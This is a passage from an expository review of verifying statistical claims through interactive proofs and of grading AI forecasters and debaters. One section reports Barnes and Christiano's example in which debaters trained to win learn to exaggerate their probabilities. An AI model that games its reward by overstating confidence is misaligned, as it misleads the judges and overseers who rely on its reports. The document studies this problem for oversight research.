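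"Far" here is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the shares of records that two distributions assign to the same group of values. Suppose the company says that its test cases cover a million combinations of symptoms equally often, but half the combinations never occur and the rest are equally common. The missing half should make up 50% of the cases but makes up none, so the distance from a uniform distribution is 0.5.

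A verifier working alone can detect missing combinations only by looking for repeats. In 100 random cases, the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.005 if coverage is uniform and 0.01 if half the combinations are missing, so the verifier will almost always see no repeats either way. In 5,000 cases, the expected numbers are about 12 and 25, which the verifier can usually tell apart. The number of cases needed grows with the square root of the number of possible combinations.

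Other quantities take far more data. Entropy measures how unpredictable a randomly drawn record is, and support size is the number of different values that occur at all. Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, showed that a prover can greatly reduce the number of records needed to check either one. With k possible values, and ignoring constants and smaller factors, the numbers are:

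| Claim | Verifier alone | With a prover | For a million values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values are equally common | √k | √k | 1,000 either way |
| The entropy is a stated number | k/log k | √k | 72,000 alone, 1,000 with a prover |
| A stated number of values occur | k/log k | √k | 72,000 alone, 1,000 with a prover |

A long message can sometimes replace even more records. If the company says that at most 500,000 of the million combinations occur, Chiesa and Gur's verifier asks for a list of them, draws some random cases, and rejects the claim if any case is not on the list. If every list of that length would leave out at least 10% of the cases, the verifier will reject the claim about 96% of the time after drawing 30 cases. A list that leaves out one case in a million would almost certainly pass.

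Herman and Rothblum (2024), in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, extended the square-root result to nearly any property that a computer could check efficiently from a full description of the distribution. A judge could use their method to check an analyst's claim that a statistical model fits a data set about as well as any other model of its kind. The method assumes that the prover cannot break a standard cryptographic tool, and it requires only four messages between the prover and the judge.

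### Why a prover cannot vouch for uniformity

A prover doesn't reduce the number of records needed to check that all values are equally common, however much it says. Chiesa and Gur's proof is short. Suppose someone had a procedure that could verify uniformity over a million values with 50 records and the help of a prover. The verifier could then do without the prover:

1. The verifier knows what a uniform distribution looks like, so it can work out everything an honest prover would say about one.
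2. It draws 50 real records and plays both parts of the conversation itself.
3. If the data are uniform, it accepts at least two thirds of the time, because it has played the honest prover correctly.
4. If the data are far from uniform, it accepts at most a third of the time, because no prover can do better than that, including the one it is imitating.

The verifier would therefore have a test that works with 50 records and no help. But mathematicians have proved that any unaided test of this kind needs on the order of √k records for k values, or about 1,000 for a million values, so the procedure cannot exist.

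Chiesa and Gur stated this for a prover who sends a single message. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, note that the argument also covers long conversations and several provers, in a model where all the provers may be lying. The argument requires the claim to specify a single distribution that the verifier already knows. If a prover truthfully says that the data are uniform, for example, the verifier could already have written down whatever the prover tells it.

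### A blind test for data that are not uniform

In November 2026, Canonne and colleagues showed that a prover can convince a verifier of the opposite claim, that data are far from uniform, with a number of records that doesn't grow with the number of possible values. A company that sells data usually wants to prove that they contain some pattern, because uniform data would look like random noise.

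The basic procedure resembles a blind taste test. For the million combinations of symptoms, it works like this:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin.
2. On heads, it draws a real case from the company's data. On tails, it makes up a case by choosing one of the million combinations at random.
3. It sends the combination to the prover without saying where it came from.
4. The prover guesses whether the case is real or invented.
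5. The verifier accepts if the guess is right.

If half the combinations never occur in the data, the prover says "real" when it receives one that does occur and "invented" otherwise. It is right every time the coin lands heads (a real case) and half the time it lands tails (an invented case), or 75% overall. If the data are uniform, real and invented cases look the same, and no prover can guess right more than 50% of the time. In general, the best success rate is (1 + d)/2, where d is the data's distance from uniform.

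The verifier can repeat this 50 times and accept if the prover is right at least 32 times. A dishonest prover whose data are uniform then succeeds about 3% of the time, and an honest one fails about 3% of the time. The verifier uses about 25 real cases on average, even if there are a billion combinations. The simulation argument doesn't apply because the verifier doesn't know which combinations are missing, so it can't simulate the prover.

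The number of rounds is constant only for a given distance d. If d is 0.1, the prover is right just 55% of the time, and a test with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 780 rounds. The test is also a poor way to check a single rate. A claimed 87% and a true 80% are 0.07 apart, so the critic would need about 1,600 rounds, around 800 of them with real records, to show that the claim is wrong. The critic could show the same thing by counting the correct diagnoses in 200 records.

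The coin must stay secret, since a prover who could see it would always guess right. Chiesa and Gur had already shown how much data a secret coin can save. In one of their examples, adapted here to a calendar, a clinic claims that it never sees patients on two consecutive days. The verifier draws a random appointment and flips a secret coin to decide whether to move its date forward by one day. It then shows the prover the resulting date and asks for the original. If the claim is true, only one of the two possible dates can have had patients, so the prover always knows the answer. If many appointments fall on consecutive days, the prover often has to guess.

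The blind test also works for claims about relationships. To show that the dose of a drug is related to recovery, a prover has to distinguish real patients from artificial ones, which the verifier makes by combining one patient's dose with another's recovery. If dose and recovery are unrelated, the artificial patients look just like the real ones. Each round takes two real records, however many doses and outcomes there are. Claims of no relationship need many more records. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) showed that verifying independence takes on the order of √k records, ignoring smaller factors.

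A similar difference exists for claims about the shape of data, such as the claim that a disease becomes steadily more common with age. The verifier can fit the best steadily rising curve to a few records, and the prover can then use the blind test to show that the real data are far from that curve. Canonne and colleagues prove that this works for any family of shapes that the verifier can learn from few records. Proving that the data fit the family still takes on the order of √k records if the family includes the uniform distribution.

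### What an honest critic can add

In a debate about whether data are uniform, the critic argues that they are not, so an honest critic who knows the data can use the blind test to win with a few dozen records. The square-root limit still applies to a verifier when everyone they hear from may be lying, but a debate is meant to have an honest party on one side.

If the critic is willing to reveal what it knows, it can use an even simpler method. It names the 500,000 combinations that never occur, and the judge draws ten cases. If the data are uniform, the chance that all ten avoid the named combinations is about 1 in 1,000. This method needs fewer records than the blind test but a much longer message.

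The same method works against more detailed claims. Suppose the company publishes a table of how often each combination occurs. A critic who knows the true frequencies can name a group of combinations whose total share is wrong, so the judge only has to check one rate. If the group's share is 87% in the table but really 80%, about 200 trusted samples are enough, however long the table is. A dishonest critic who attacks a correct table will usually lose, because the group's share in the sample will be close to the published one.

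The critic must name the group before the judge draws the records. Otherwise, the critic could look at 100 random records and name exactly the 100 combinations they contain. That group would cover the whole sample but only 0.01% of the possible combinations, so the data would look very uneven even if they were uniform.

The critic also has to know which group to name. If a critic has 100 cases of its own, drawn from a million possible combinations, each case will probably be a different combination, and the critic will have no idea which combinations are missing. Canonne and colleagues assume a prover who knows the whole distribution, as a company selling its own data might. An independent critic will more often be in the judge's position, with a slightly larger sample.

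### What the parties reveal to each other

Naming the missing combinations gives away what makes the data valuable. The blind test can keep that information secret if the test is a zero-knowledge proof, the kind Google used for its quantum algorithm. Showing that a proof is zero-knowledge usually means showing that the verifier could have written a realistic transcript without the prover. When the prover always guesses right, the verifier can easily write one because it already knows how each coin landed.

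A prover who is right only 75% of the time reveals information about the data. When it mistakes an invented combination for a real one, the verifier learns that this combination does occur in the data. To prevent this, Canonne and colleagues have the verifier group several records into bundles, so that real bundles look very different from invented ones and the prover makes almost no mistakes. This works only if the distance the verifier treats as "close to uniform" is less than the square of the distance it treats as "far". If far means 0.5, close must mean less than 0.25.

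The guarantee also holds only if the verifier follows the rules. A dishonest verifier could send a particular person's rare combination of symptoms, and the prover's guess would reveal whether such a patient is in the data. Canonne and colleagues leave protection against dishonest verifiers as an open problem.

They also designed a version with two provers, each of whom knows only its own data. For example, two hospitals might want to convince a buyer that their patients are different enough to make both data sets worth buying. The buyer secretly chooses one hospital, draws one of its records and sends the value to both. Each hospital reports roughly how common that value is in its own data, and the buyer guesses that the record came from the hospital that gave the higher figure. If the two data sets have the same distribution, the hospitals' answers cannot help the buyer guess right more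 than half the time. The buyer again needs only a constant number of records, whereas a buyer working alone would need on the order of k^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million possible values.

Neither hospital learns anything about the other's data that it could not have learned otherwise. The buyer does learn how common certain values are, and it is unknown whether a general version can avoid this. Unlike opponents in a debate, the two hospitals want the same verdict.

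The verifier may also have data to keep private. In the blind test, it sends real records, which might come from its own patients, to a prover it doesn't trust. Du and colleagues therefore studied proofs with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what the prover sees. Adding or removing a record can multiply the probability of any set of transcripts by at most e^ε (about 1.1 when ε is 0.1), apart from a small allowance δ.

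Strict privacy removes the advantage of a secret coin. If ε is at most about 1/√s, where s is the number of records the verifier draws (about 0.01 for 10,000 records), then any private procedure with one question and one answer has an equivalent in which the verifier sends only random numbers unrelated to its records. This is because the verifier's message hardly depends on which records it drew, so the prover could mostly have predicted the message, and it hides little useful information.

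Chiesa and Gur proved that without secret coins, the number of records the verifier uses times the number of bits exchanged must be at least roughly the number of records the verifier would need alone. A strictly private verifier who uses very few records must therefore accept a long message, such as the critic's list of missing combinations. Secret coins can help again when privacy is very loose, with ε at least on the order of log s.

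Privacy also requires more records. The general conversion for procedures without secret coins multiplies the number of records by about 6/ε, or 60 when ε is 0.1. For claims that don't depend on how the values are labeled, such as those about entropy, Du and colleagues found a method that needs fewer, on the order of (k/ε)^(2/3). With a million values and an ε of 0.1, that is about 46,000 records, compared with 10,000 for the same kind of procedure without privacy. They also withdrew an earlier version's claim about private proofs that are secure only against provers with limited computing power, because it contained an error.

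### Fixing the data before the audit

All of these methods need randomly selected records, which often only the company making the claim can supply. If the company sends 200 cases, it can choose which ones to send or alter them. If its software is actually right 80% of the time, falsifying only about 14 of the 200 cases would make it look right 87% of the time.

A commitment makes this harder. The company first publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the data in such a way that nobody can practically find different data with the same hash. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes how to add a random number before hashing, so that the published string doesn't reveal what the company has committed to. For a large data set, the company can build a Merkle tree, as in *PrivaDE* (2025):

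1. It hashes each record separately.
2. It hashes the results together in pairs, then pairs up those results, until a single hash is left, and publishes that one.
3. After publication, someone outside the company draws record numbers at random.
4. The company reveals each of those records, along with the neighboring hashes on the path to the top.
5. Anyone can recompute the top hash and check that it matches the published one.

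For a million records, each path contains 20 hashes. The company can no longer change a record once it knows which ones the auditor has chosen. To raise its apparent success rate by seven points, it would have to falsify 70,000 records before the auditor chooses.

It could still do so, since software can write 70,000 false records quickly. A commitment prevents later changes, but it doesn't show that the records were genuine. To show that, someone independent must vouch for each record when it is created. For example, the hospital could sign every diagnosis.

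Leaving records out is just as effective. If the company has 10,000 cases and 8,000 correct diagnoses, it can drop 805 of its 2,000 mistakes before committing. The remaining records then have a success rate of 87%, and an audit of any size will confirm it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) states that a sample shows the quality of the committed items but does not show that none are missing. Election auditors address the same problem with a separate compliance audit.

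The paper describes two other precautions. If the company fails to reveal a selected record, the auditor must count that record as a failure, because otherwise the company would withhold the bad ones. An identifiable party must also answer for each commitment, which limits repeated attempts. If a test catches a false claim 80% of the time, a company that could start over unnoticed would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

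A random check is better at finding widespread changes than rare ones. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) proposes checking a random selection of data blocks because checking every block takes too long for large data sets. A check of 300 blocks will find at least one altered block about 95% of the time if somebody has altered 1% of them, but only 3% of the time if somebody has altered one block in 10,000.

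Canonne and colleagues suggest that a commitment by the prover could supply the few records their verifier needs. A company selling data might be more willing to reveal 25 records to each customer than 1,000. But an ordinary audit would ruin the blind test, because the company would recognize a record it had just revealed when the verifier sent it back, and could then guess right even if its data were uniform. Someone else would have to deliver the records without letting the company see which ones the verifier had drawn.

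### When the judge has no trusted records

A judge with no access to the distribution cannot verify a claim about it, as Herman and Rothblum say at the start of their 2024 paper. The reason, as with the unopened log, is that a company whose software is right 80% of the time can say everything that one whose software is right 87% of the time would say.

The average number of records can be very small, though. Canonne and colleagues propose, as future work, that the verifier have real records in only some rounds and send similar-looking questions in the others. If the prover can't tell which rounds are which and loses something each time the verifier rejects, its best strategy would be to answer every question as if the verifier had real data. Nobody has yet worked out how large the penalty must be or how often the verifier needs real records. The idea is similar to opening a random share of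 server logs, and it fails if the verifier never has real records.

Another option is to give the verifier a more powerful way to draw records. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) lets the verifier ask for a random record from among those with certain values. With a prover's help, the number of requests grows with a power of the logarithm of k, much more slowly than the square root. But somebody has to answer those requests honestly, and a company that controls the database could cheat on them as easily as on a sample.

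### Rates in ordinary arguments

These results are theorems about tables with a known list of possible values. A dispute in ordinary language usually starts with what to count. If the company says that its software is "right in most cases", the debaters must first agree on what makes a diagnosis right, which patients count, and whether "most" means 51% or 87%. The judge has to fix these definitions before drawing any records, because a dishonest debater could otherwise change them whenever a sample went against their claim.

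The judge must also be able to read the answer from each record. Suppose doctors check the diagnoses and are wrong 5% of the time in both directions. Software with a true success rate of 87% will then appear right 83.3% of the time, and software with a rate of 80% will appear right 77% of the time. If the judge knows how often the doctors are wrong, it needs about 300 records instead of 200. If it doesn't, it may reject a true claim because of the doctors' mistakes, and a larger sample will make that more likely.

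The prediction in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' caffeine review that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a study is also a statistical claim. Here the trusted samples are human raters chosen at random. Distinguishing three quarters from two thirds at the usual standard takes about 220 raters for that one study. The debate can narrow a long review to a single question, but it doesn't reduce the number of raters needed to answer it.

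Even perfect records describe only the population they came from. A random sample from the company's ten client hospitals can show how often the software was right there. Whether it will do as well in a rural clinic depends on how similar the patients are. The debaters can argue about this, but the sample doesn't contain the evidence to settle it. The sample also can't include next year's patients, because they have no records yet.

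## Forecasts: what can be graded before the outcome, and what must wait

A judge can't randomly sample next year's records, so a critic has no evidence today that would refute a forecast. Suppose one debater gives a company a 30% chance of defaulting on its debt before the end of 2028, and the other gives it 10%. The critic may be able to show that the first debater misread the accounts, which would remove one reason for the 30% estimate but wouldn't show that the estimate is wrong. Both debaters already accept that the company might or might not default.

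Even the outcome will do little to settle which figure is right. A default is three times as likely at 30% as at 10%, while survival is only about 1.3 times as likely at 10% as at 30%. A judge who began equally confident in both figures would end up 75% confident in 30% after a default, or 56% confident in 10% if the company survived.

### Winning often and forecasting well

Barnes and Christiano noticed that a contest with a winner and a loser handles probabilities badly. In their example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If whoever gave the better answer in hindsight wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, so training debaters to win teaches them to exaggerate.

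A logarithmic score reverses the result. Each debater receives the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, so zero is a perfect score:

| Debater's statement | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.020 | −3.91 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.21 | −0.184 |

Barnes and Christiano therefore train debaters to maximize their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

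This takes many questions to work. The exaggerator gains 0.02 points on the honest debater each time a claim turns out true and loses 5.3 points the first time one turns out false, so the exaggerator is ahead until then. There is still an even chance that every claim was true after 34 such questions, and a 13% chance after 100.

The choice of score matters too. Saying 99.99% when the right probability is 98% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, which would be hard to notice in an average over many kinds of question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a related example in which half the questions are coin flips and half are rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips has an average squared error of 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but does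 somewhat better on the coin flips can get about 0.10. A trainer who rewards the lower average will favor the second forecaster, even if only the rare events matter.

### Learning from outcomes

A trainer who wants to reward forecasts by outcome doesn't always have to wait. A model whose training data end in early 2024 has no record of that autumn, so those months can serve as its future. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used this idea at the company Lightning Rod Labs:

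1. Software freezes a collection of news articles at a certain date and writes a yes-or-no question about an event due after it.
2. The model, Qwen3-32B, reads only articles from before that date, reasons about the question and states a probability. It does this four times.
3. A different model reads later news and decides what happened, without seeing the forecasts.
4. Each attempt earns its logarithmic score, and training favors the attempts that beat the average of the four.

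The training set had 5,120 questions, with forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025. The test questions used later dates. The same software wrote 500 of them, and people wrote the other 293 for Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Turtel and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one, the median of seven forecasts from the untrained one, and a model seven times larger. Lower numbers are better throughout. Calibration error is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

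| Forecaster | Brier score, Metaculus | Brier score, software's questions | Calibration error, Metaculus | Calibration error, software's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.198 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Before training, the model was barely better than always answering 50%. The training clearly worked, and nobody had to judge whether the model's reasoning was sound. Turtel and colleagues point out that an AI judge only rereads the information the forecaster already had, while an outcome adds new information.

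The forecasts were for events days to several weeks away. The method can't work for much longer forecasts, because the outcome must come after the model's training data end and before the training run begins. To train on ten-year forecasts this way, someone would need a model whose training data ended at least ten years ago.

Outcomes can also grade forecasts other than yes or no. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) scores written answers, such as the name of the next company to default. Under the ordinary Brier rule, a forecaster could name an absurd company, give it a 0% chance and score perfectly. The paper's rule subtracts a further point for any wrong answer. A forecaster that believes its answer has probability p, and reports p, then expects a score of p² − 1, so it does best by naming the company it thinks most likely and stating its real confidence.

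Forecasters can record predictions about future events and wait for the outcomes. In *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), AI agents publish a cryptographic hash of their forecasts, which commits them to the forecasts without revealing them, and disclose the numbers after the deadline. The questions come from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. An agent's score is the market's squared error minus its own. If the market price implies a 60% chance, the agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

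Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to detect an average advantage of 0.02 over the market with 80% power, and four times as many to detect 0.01. Their reported comparisons between agents come from a simulation. Many long-range forecasts can be pending at once, so 350 predictions about 2028 need not take longer to resolve than one. But if most of them depend on whether there is a recession, they provide much less evidence than 350 independent forecasts.

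### From weeks to years

A trainer who can grade only short forecasts relies on what Christiano calls transfer, hoping that the skill carries over to forecasts that nobody can check. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a case where the ranking of models reverses as the forecast horizon lengthens.

One study ran games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, between AI players and stopped each game partway through. Models read a written report on the state of the world and forecast quantities such as each civilization's treasury, territory and population at later turns. Each model gave a range of values instead of a single probability, and the score compared the whole range with the outcome. More capable models tended to make better forecasts at the shortest horizon (a correlation of 0.67) but worse ones at the longest (−0.42).

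The reason seems to be that the stronger models detected runaway growth and raised the top of their range to follow it, and then a war or a collapse broke the trend. The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics where cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention, and +0.61 when growth was linear before the drop.

The pattern also appeared in measles records from American states between 1928 and 1962. Merrill and colleagues used every season with adequate data, not only those with dramatic outbreaks. More capable models tended to forecast better two weeks ahead (correlation 0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). Telling the models that the numbers described a communicable disease removed most of the long-range effect, but such context didn't help with hyperinflation. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s, its output mentioned that a currency reform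 might stabilize them, but its forecasts still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

The problem did not show up in yes-or-no scores, because more capable models did better on paired yes-or-no questions about the same games, even at long range. A trainer who rewards only yes-or-no answers, as Turtel and colleagues did, could therefore see scores improve while the model becomes worse at estimating how bad things might get.

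These results concern series that grow ever faster and may then break. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no reversal. The results also come from comparing existing models with one another. A direct test of transfer would involve training one model only on short forecasts and then scoring it on long ones. No published study appears to have done this.

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) comes closer, because it trained models on stock-market outcomes and reported short and long horizons separately. The trained model with 30 billion parameters scored higher than GLM-5.3, a larger model without this training, on short horizons (56.4 to 48.9) but lower on long ones (52.3 to 57.4). The training may have taught mostly short-range skill, or the larger model may already have been better at long forecasts.

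Models' forecasts were generally more accurate close to the event, even though they did better against prediction markets early on. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that several leading models were more accurate than the market well before an event but less accurate than the market near the end. In *TimeSeek* (2026), four of ten models beat the market price just after trading opened, but shortly before it closed all ten had average squared errors more than 1.7 times the market's. The early price is probably easier to beat because few people have traded by then.

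Simulated worlds avoid the wait, since the experimenter can run the game to its end at once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which describes the Freeciv questions in more detail, found that models could read the reports almost perfectly and that their errors grew as they forecast further ahead. Among 30 models, rankings in the simulation had a correlation of 0.43 with rankings on real-world questions. This suggests a shared skill, but a model that has learned to forecast wars between computer players may still have little knowledge of corporate debt.

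### Betting against oneself

Some forecasts are wrong whatever happens. Suppose a debater gives a company a 60% chance of defaulting and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of not defaulting. Whether or not it defaults, one answer has a squared error of 0.16 and the other 0.36, for a total of 0.52. Answering 50% to both questions would give a lower total, 0.50, in either case.

Someone who believed a company had a 60% chance of defaulting and a 60% chance of not defaulting would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it defaults, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so this person would spend $1.20 to get $1.00. The judge can point out this mistake before anyone knows whether the company will default.

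In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues applied ten consistency rules to AI forecasters. Under the rule for conditional forecasts, a debater who says that the company has a 40% chance of losing its biggest customer, and a 50% chance of defaulting if it does, must put the chance of both at 20%. Their main measure of inconsistency is the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecaster's stated probabilities.

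They then tested whether inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate when scored against the actual outcomes. They used questions from two forecasting sites and questions that software had written from news articles. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and later Brier scores, so a high number means the consistency check was a good guide to accuracy.

| Measure | Forecasting sites | News articles |
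|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional rule predicted accuracy very well. The simple test with an event and its opposite did not reliably predict it, and on the news questions the more consistent forecasters were somewhat less accurate. The last row suggests that part of the correlation may reflect general ability, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, because better models tend to be better at everything. A different measure of inconsistency gave higher figures for the ten rules together, 0.85 and 0.66.

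Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o mini that generated related questions, answered them, and adjusted its answers until a bettor could no longer exploit them. The answers became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other rules reliably improved. A model rewarded for consistency during training could satisfy several of the rules by answering 50% to every question.

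As with cross-examination, a debater whose probabilities are consistent with each other passes the test even if those probabilities are badly wrong. For example, a debater who gives the company a 90% chance of defaulting and a 10% chance of surviving passes. But the two squared errors add up to 0.02 if the company defaults and 1.62 if it survives.

All the questions behind these correlations resolved between May and August 2024, so the correlations apply to short-term forecasts. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Forecasters can take these checks now, but no one will know whether consistency predicts accuracy over that longer period until the questions resolve.

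### Auditing the reasons for a number

A critic can examine more of a forecast if the forecaster shows how each piece of evidence changed the probability. Most AI forecasters gather evidence, discuss it in prose and then state a number that doesn't follow from the discussion. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) requires a calculation instead. The agent first derives a base probability from a standard quantitative model. It then lists the circumstances the model leaves out, gives each one a multiplier and applies the multipliers to the odds.

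For the company's debt, the agent might start from a 10% default rate among similar firms, or odds of 1 to 9. The loss of a major customer might triple the odds, and a new credit line might halve them, which gives final odds of 1 to 6, or about a 14% chance of default. A critic can check the default rate, look up the credit line and object that the company's credit rating already reflects the loss of the customer. If that objection is right, the agent has counted the same bad news twice, and the forecast falls to about 5%.

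This structure improved accuracy on live questions that resolved in April and May 2026:

| Brier score with GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search and reasoning | 0.134 | 0.103 |
| Market price when the agent answered | 0.149 | 0.106 |
| Base probability with explicit updates | 0.123 | 0.087 |

With a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, the method also beat ordinary reasoning on both prediction markets but lost to Kalshi's prices. Cao and colleagues drew many of their questions from areas such as share prices, where a standard model exists. A base rate is harder to find for an unprecedented event, and the choice of multiplier remains a judgment that no critic can refute. The scores show that writing out the calculation helps the forecaster, but not that a judge reading it could tell a good forecast from a bad one.

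Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a model on grades for its reasoning, without using outcomes. An AI judge scored each stage of the research on how well the model had searched, weighed its sources, drawn inferences, justified its probabilities and recorded its findings. A fabricated fact or an invalid probability brought a penalty of −1, whatever the other grades.

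The case for grading reasoning came from 150 attempts at 30 live questions. Attempts with a clear error in the reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without one. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes are too noisy to reveal bad reasoning. But the errors may have done little harm, in which case a reward for avoiding them would not improve forecasts much.

The later scores favor the first explanation, though not decisively. On 229 resolved questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, the model's Brier score was 0.192 before training on the grades and 0.151 after. On 126 Polymarket questions, it fell from 0.162 to 0.147. A second training method using the same grades produced smaller gains, reaching 0.176 on ForecastBench and 0.160 on Polymarket. With so few questions, the Polymarket differences could easily be due to chance.

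Grades for reasoning have the weakness Christiano described in rewards for plausible answers. Here the researchers could check the grades against events a few weeks later. A trainer who used the same grades for forecasts about 2040 would have to assume, without that check, that the grader's idea of good reasoning still led to accurate forecasts.

### Naming the facts that would change a forecast

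Debaters could shorten the wait by agreeing on an earlier event that bears on the outcome, which forecasters call a crux. For the company, it might be whether the bank renews a credit line in March. The first debater gives a 25% chance that the bank will refuse, a 60% chance of default if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't, for an overall default risk of 30%. The second debater agrees about the bank but gives a 13% chance of default after a refusal and 9% otherwise, for an overall risk of 10%. The judge learns that they disagree about how much the credit line matters, and will know in March what the bank did.

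*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models choose such events. For each of 293 Polymarket questions, a model read recent news and proposed one crux that should be settled within 30 days. The researchers then measured how far the market price moved around the time the crux was settled. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.016 bits, which is like a move from 50% to about 57%. Choosing a moment at random gave 0.007 bits, like a move from 50% to 55%. The largest move in each period averaged 0.129 bits, like a move from 50% to 71%, though nobody could have foreseen all of these moves.

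Small differences in wording mattered. One question was whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of the year. Claude's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the price moved by 0.135 bits when they did. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was whether police would arrest and charge a suspect. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted, and the price moved by 0.002 bits.

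The better cruxes carried useful information. When Dai and colleagues told other models how Claude's cruxes had turned out, those models' average Brier score on the main questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176.

Models seem to be worse at naming what their own forecasts depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a small model write nine forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games, using scouting reports, and extracted the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. They also asked the model to predict those questions from the same reports. For one game, it named free-throw performance, but its forecasts differed over matters such as how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

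The researchers pooled the predicted and actual questions, grouped those with the same meaning, and found that 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds. Shuffling the labels at random would have given 39.2%, so the predicted questions differed systematically from the actual ones. On 15 Metaculus events, the share was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% for shuffled labels, but there the model had to predict the questions without the web results that the forecasts used. Asking for more specific questions narrowed the gap in the basketball games by about a third.

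Reber and colleagues counted every disagreement equally, including trivial ones, and a larger model might do better. Still, their result suggests that when a judge asks a debater what would change its mind, the debater may answer sincerely and be wrong. Comparing several of the debater's forecasts would give the judge a better answer but would take more work.

Even a well-chosen crux settles only part of the dispute. In March, the judge can score the debaters' forecasts about the bank, on which they agreed. If the bank refuses, the judge still can't score the 60% and 13% forecasts until the end of 2028.

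### Debates about future events

Nobody appears to have published a test in which two AI systems argue for opposing forecasts, a weaker judge rules, and the researchers later compare the verdicts with what happened. Recent debate experiments have used questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic problems because they could check the solutions. The debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* were about established facts, such as American policy toward supersonic airliners in the 1970s.

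*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) reports the nearest experiment, though it had no judge and no assigned sides. Groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then revised their own forecasts. When three different models had the same information, the group's average logarithmic error fell about 4%, from 0.501 to 0.481. When the three were copies of one model, the error rose slightly, possibly by chance.

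Schneider and Schramm ran four comparisons, and only this improvement passed the usual test of significance. It is weak evidence because it would fail under a standard correction for running four comparisons. The result for identical copies matters more for debate, which usually has a model argue against a copy of itself. Copies share many mistakes, although assigning them opposite sides might bring out considerations that an open discussion would miss.

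Giving the participants different evidence seems to help more. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), each model in a group held some private information and explained its reasoning to the others. The group's Brier scores were 12 to 18% better than those of the strongest alternatives. Discussion helped little when all the models had the same information. These results support giving each agent different files.

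Discussion among models can also reduce accuracy, even after the event. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested how well models could determine how prediction-market questions had turned out. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time. When the models debated until they agreed, accuracy fell to about 76%, because confident models that were wrong persuaded others that had been right. This is also a problem for outcome-based training, since somebody has to determine the outcome. Unanimous and confident answers covered nearly half the questions and were right 97.9% of the time, so people could concentrate on the rest.

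One system, DIALECTIC, uses debate on questions with delayed outcomes. Several AI agents debate whether a startup is a good investment, and its developers tested it on past opportunities from five venture capital funds. *From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) describes its scores as coming from the models themselves, so DIALECTIC doesn't test whether a weaker judge can pick the right side.

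Manchuliantsau's own study illustrates a danger of testing on past companies. An AI judge ranked 21 startups from descriptions written as of their early years. It placed a later success above a later failure 68% of the time with the names hidden and 76% with them visible, perhaps because it recognized some of the companies. The sample is too small to be sure, but a debate about a famous startup could easily test the judge's memory instead of the arguments.

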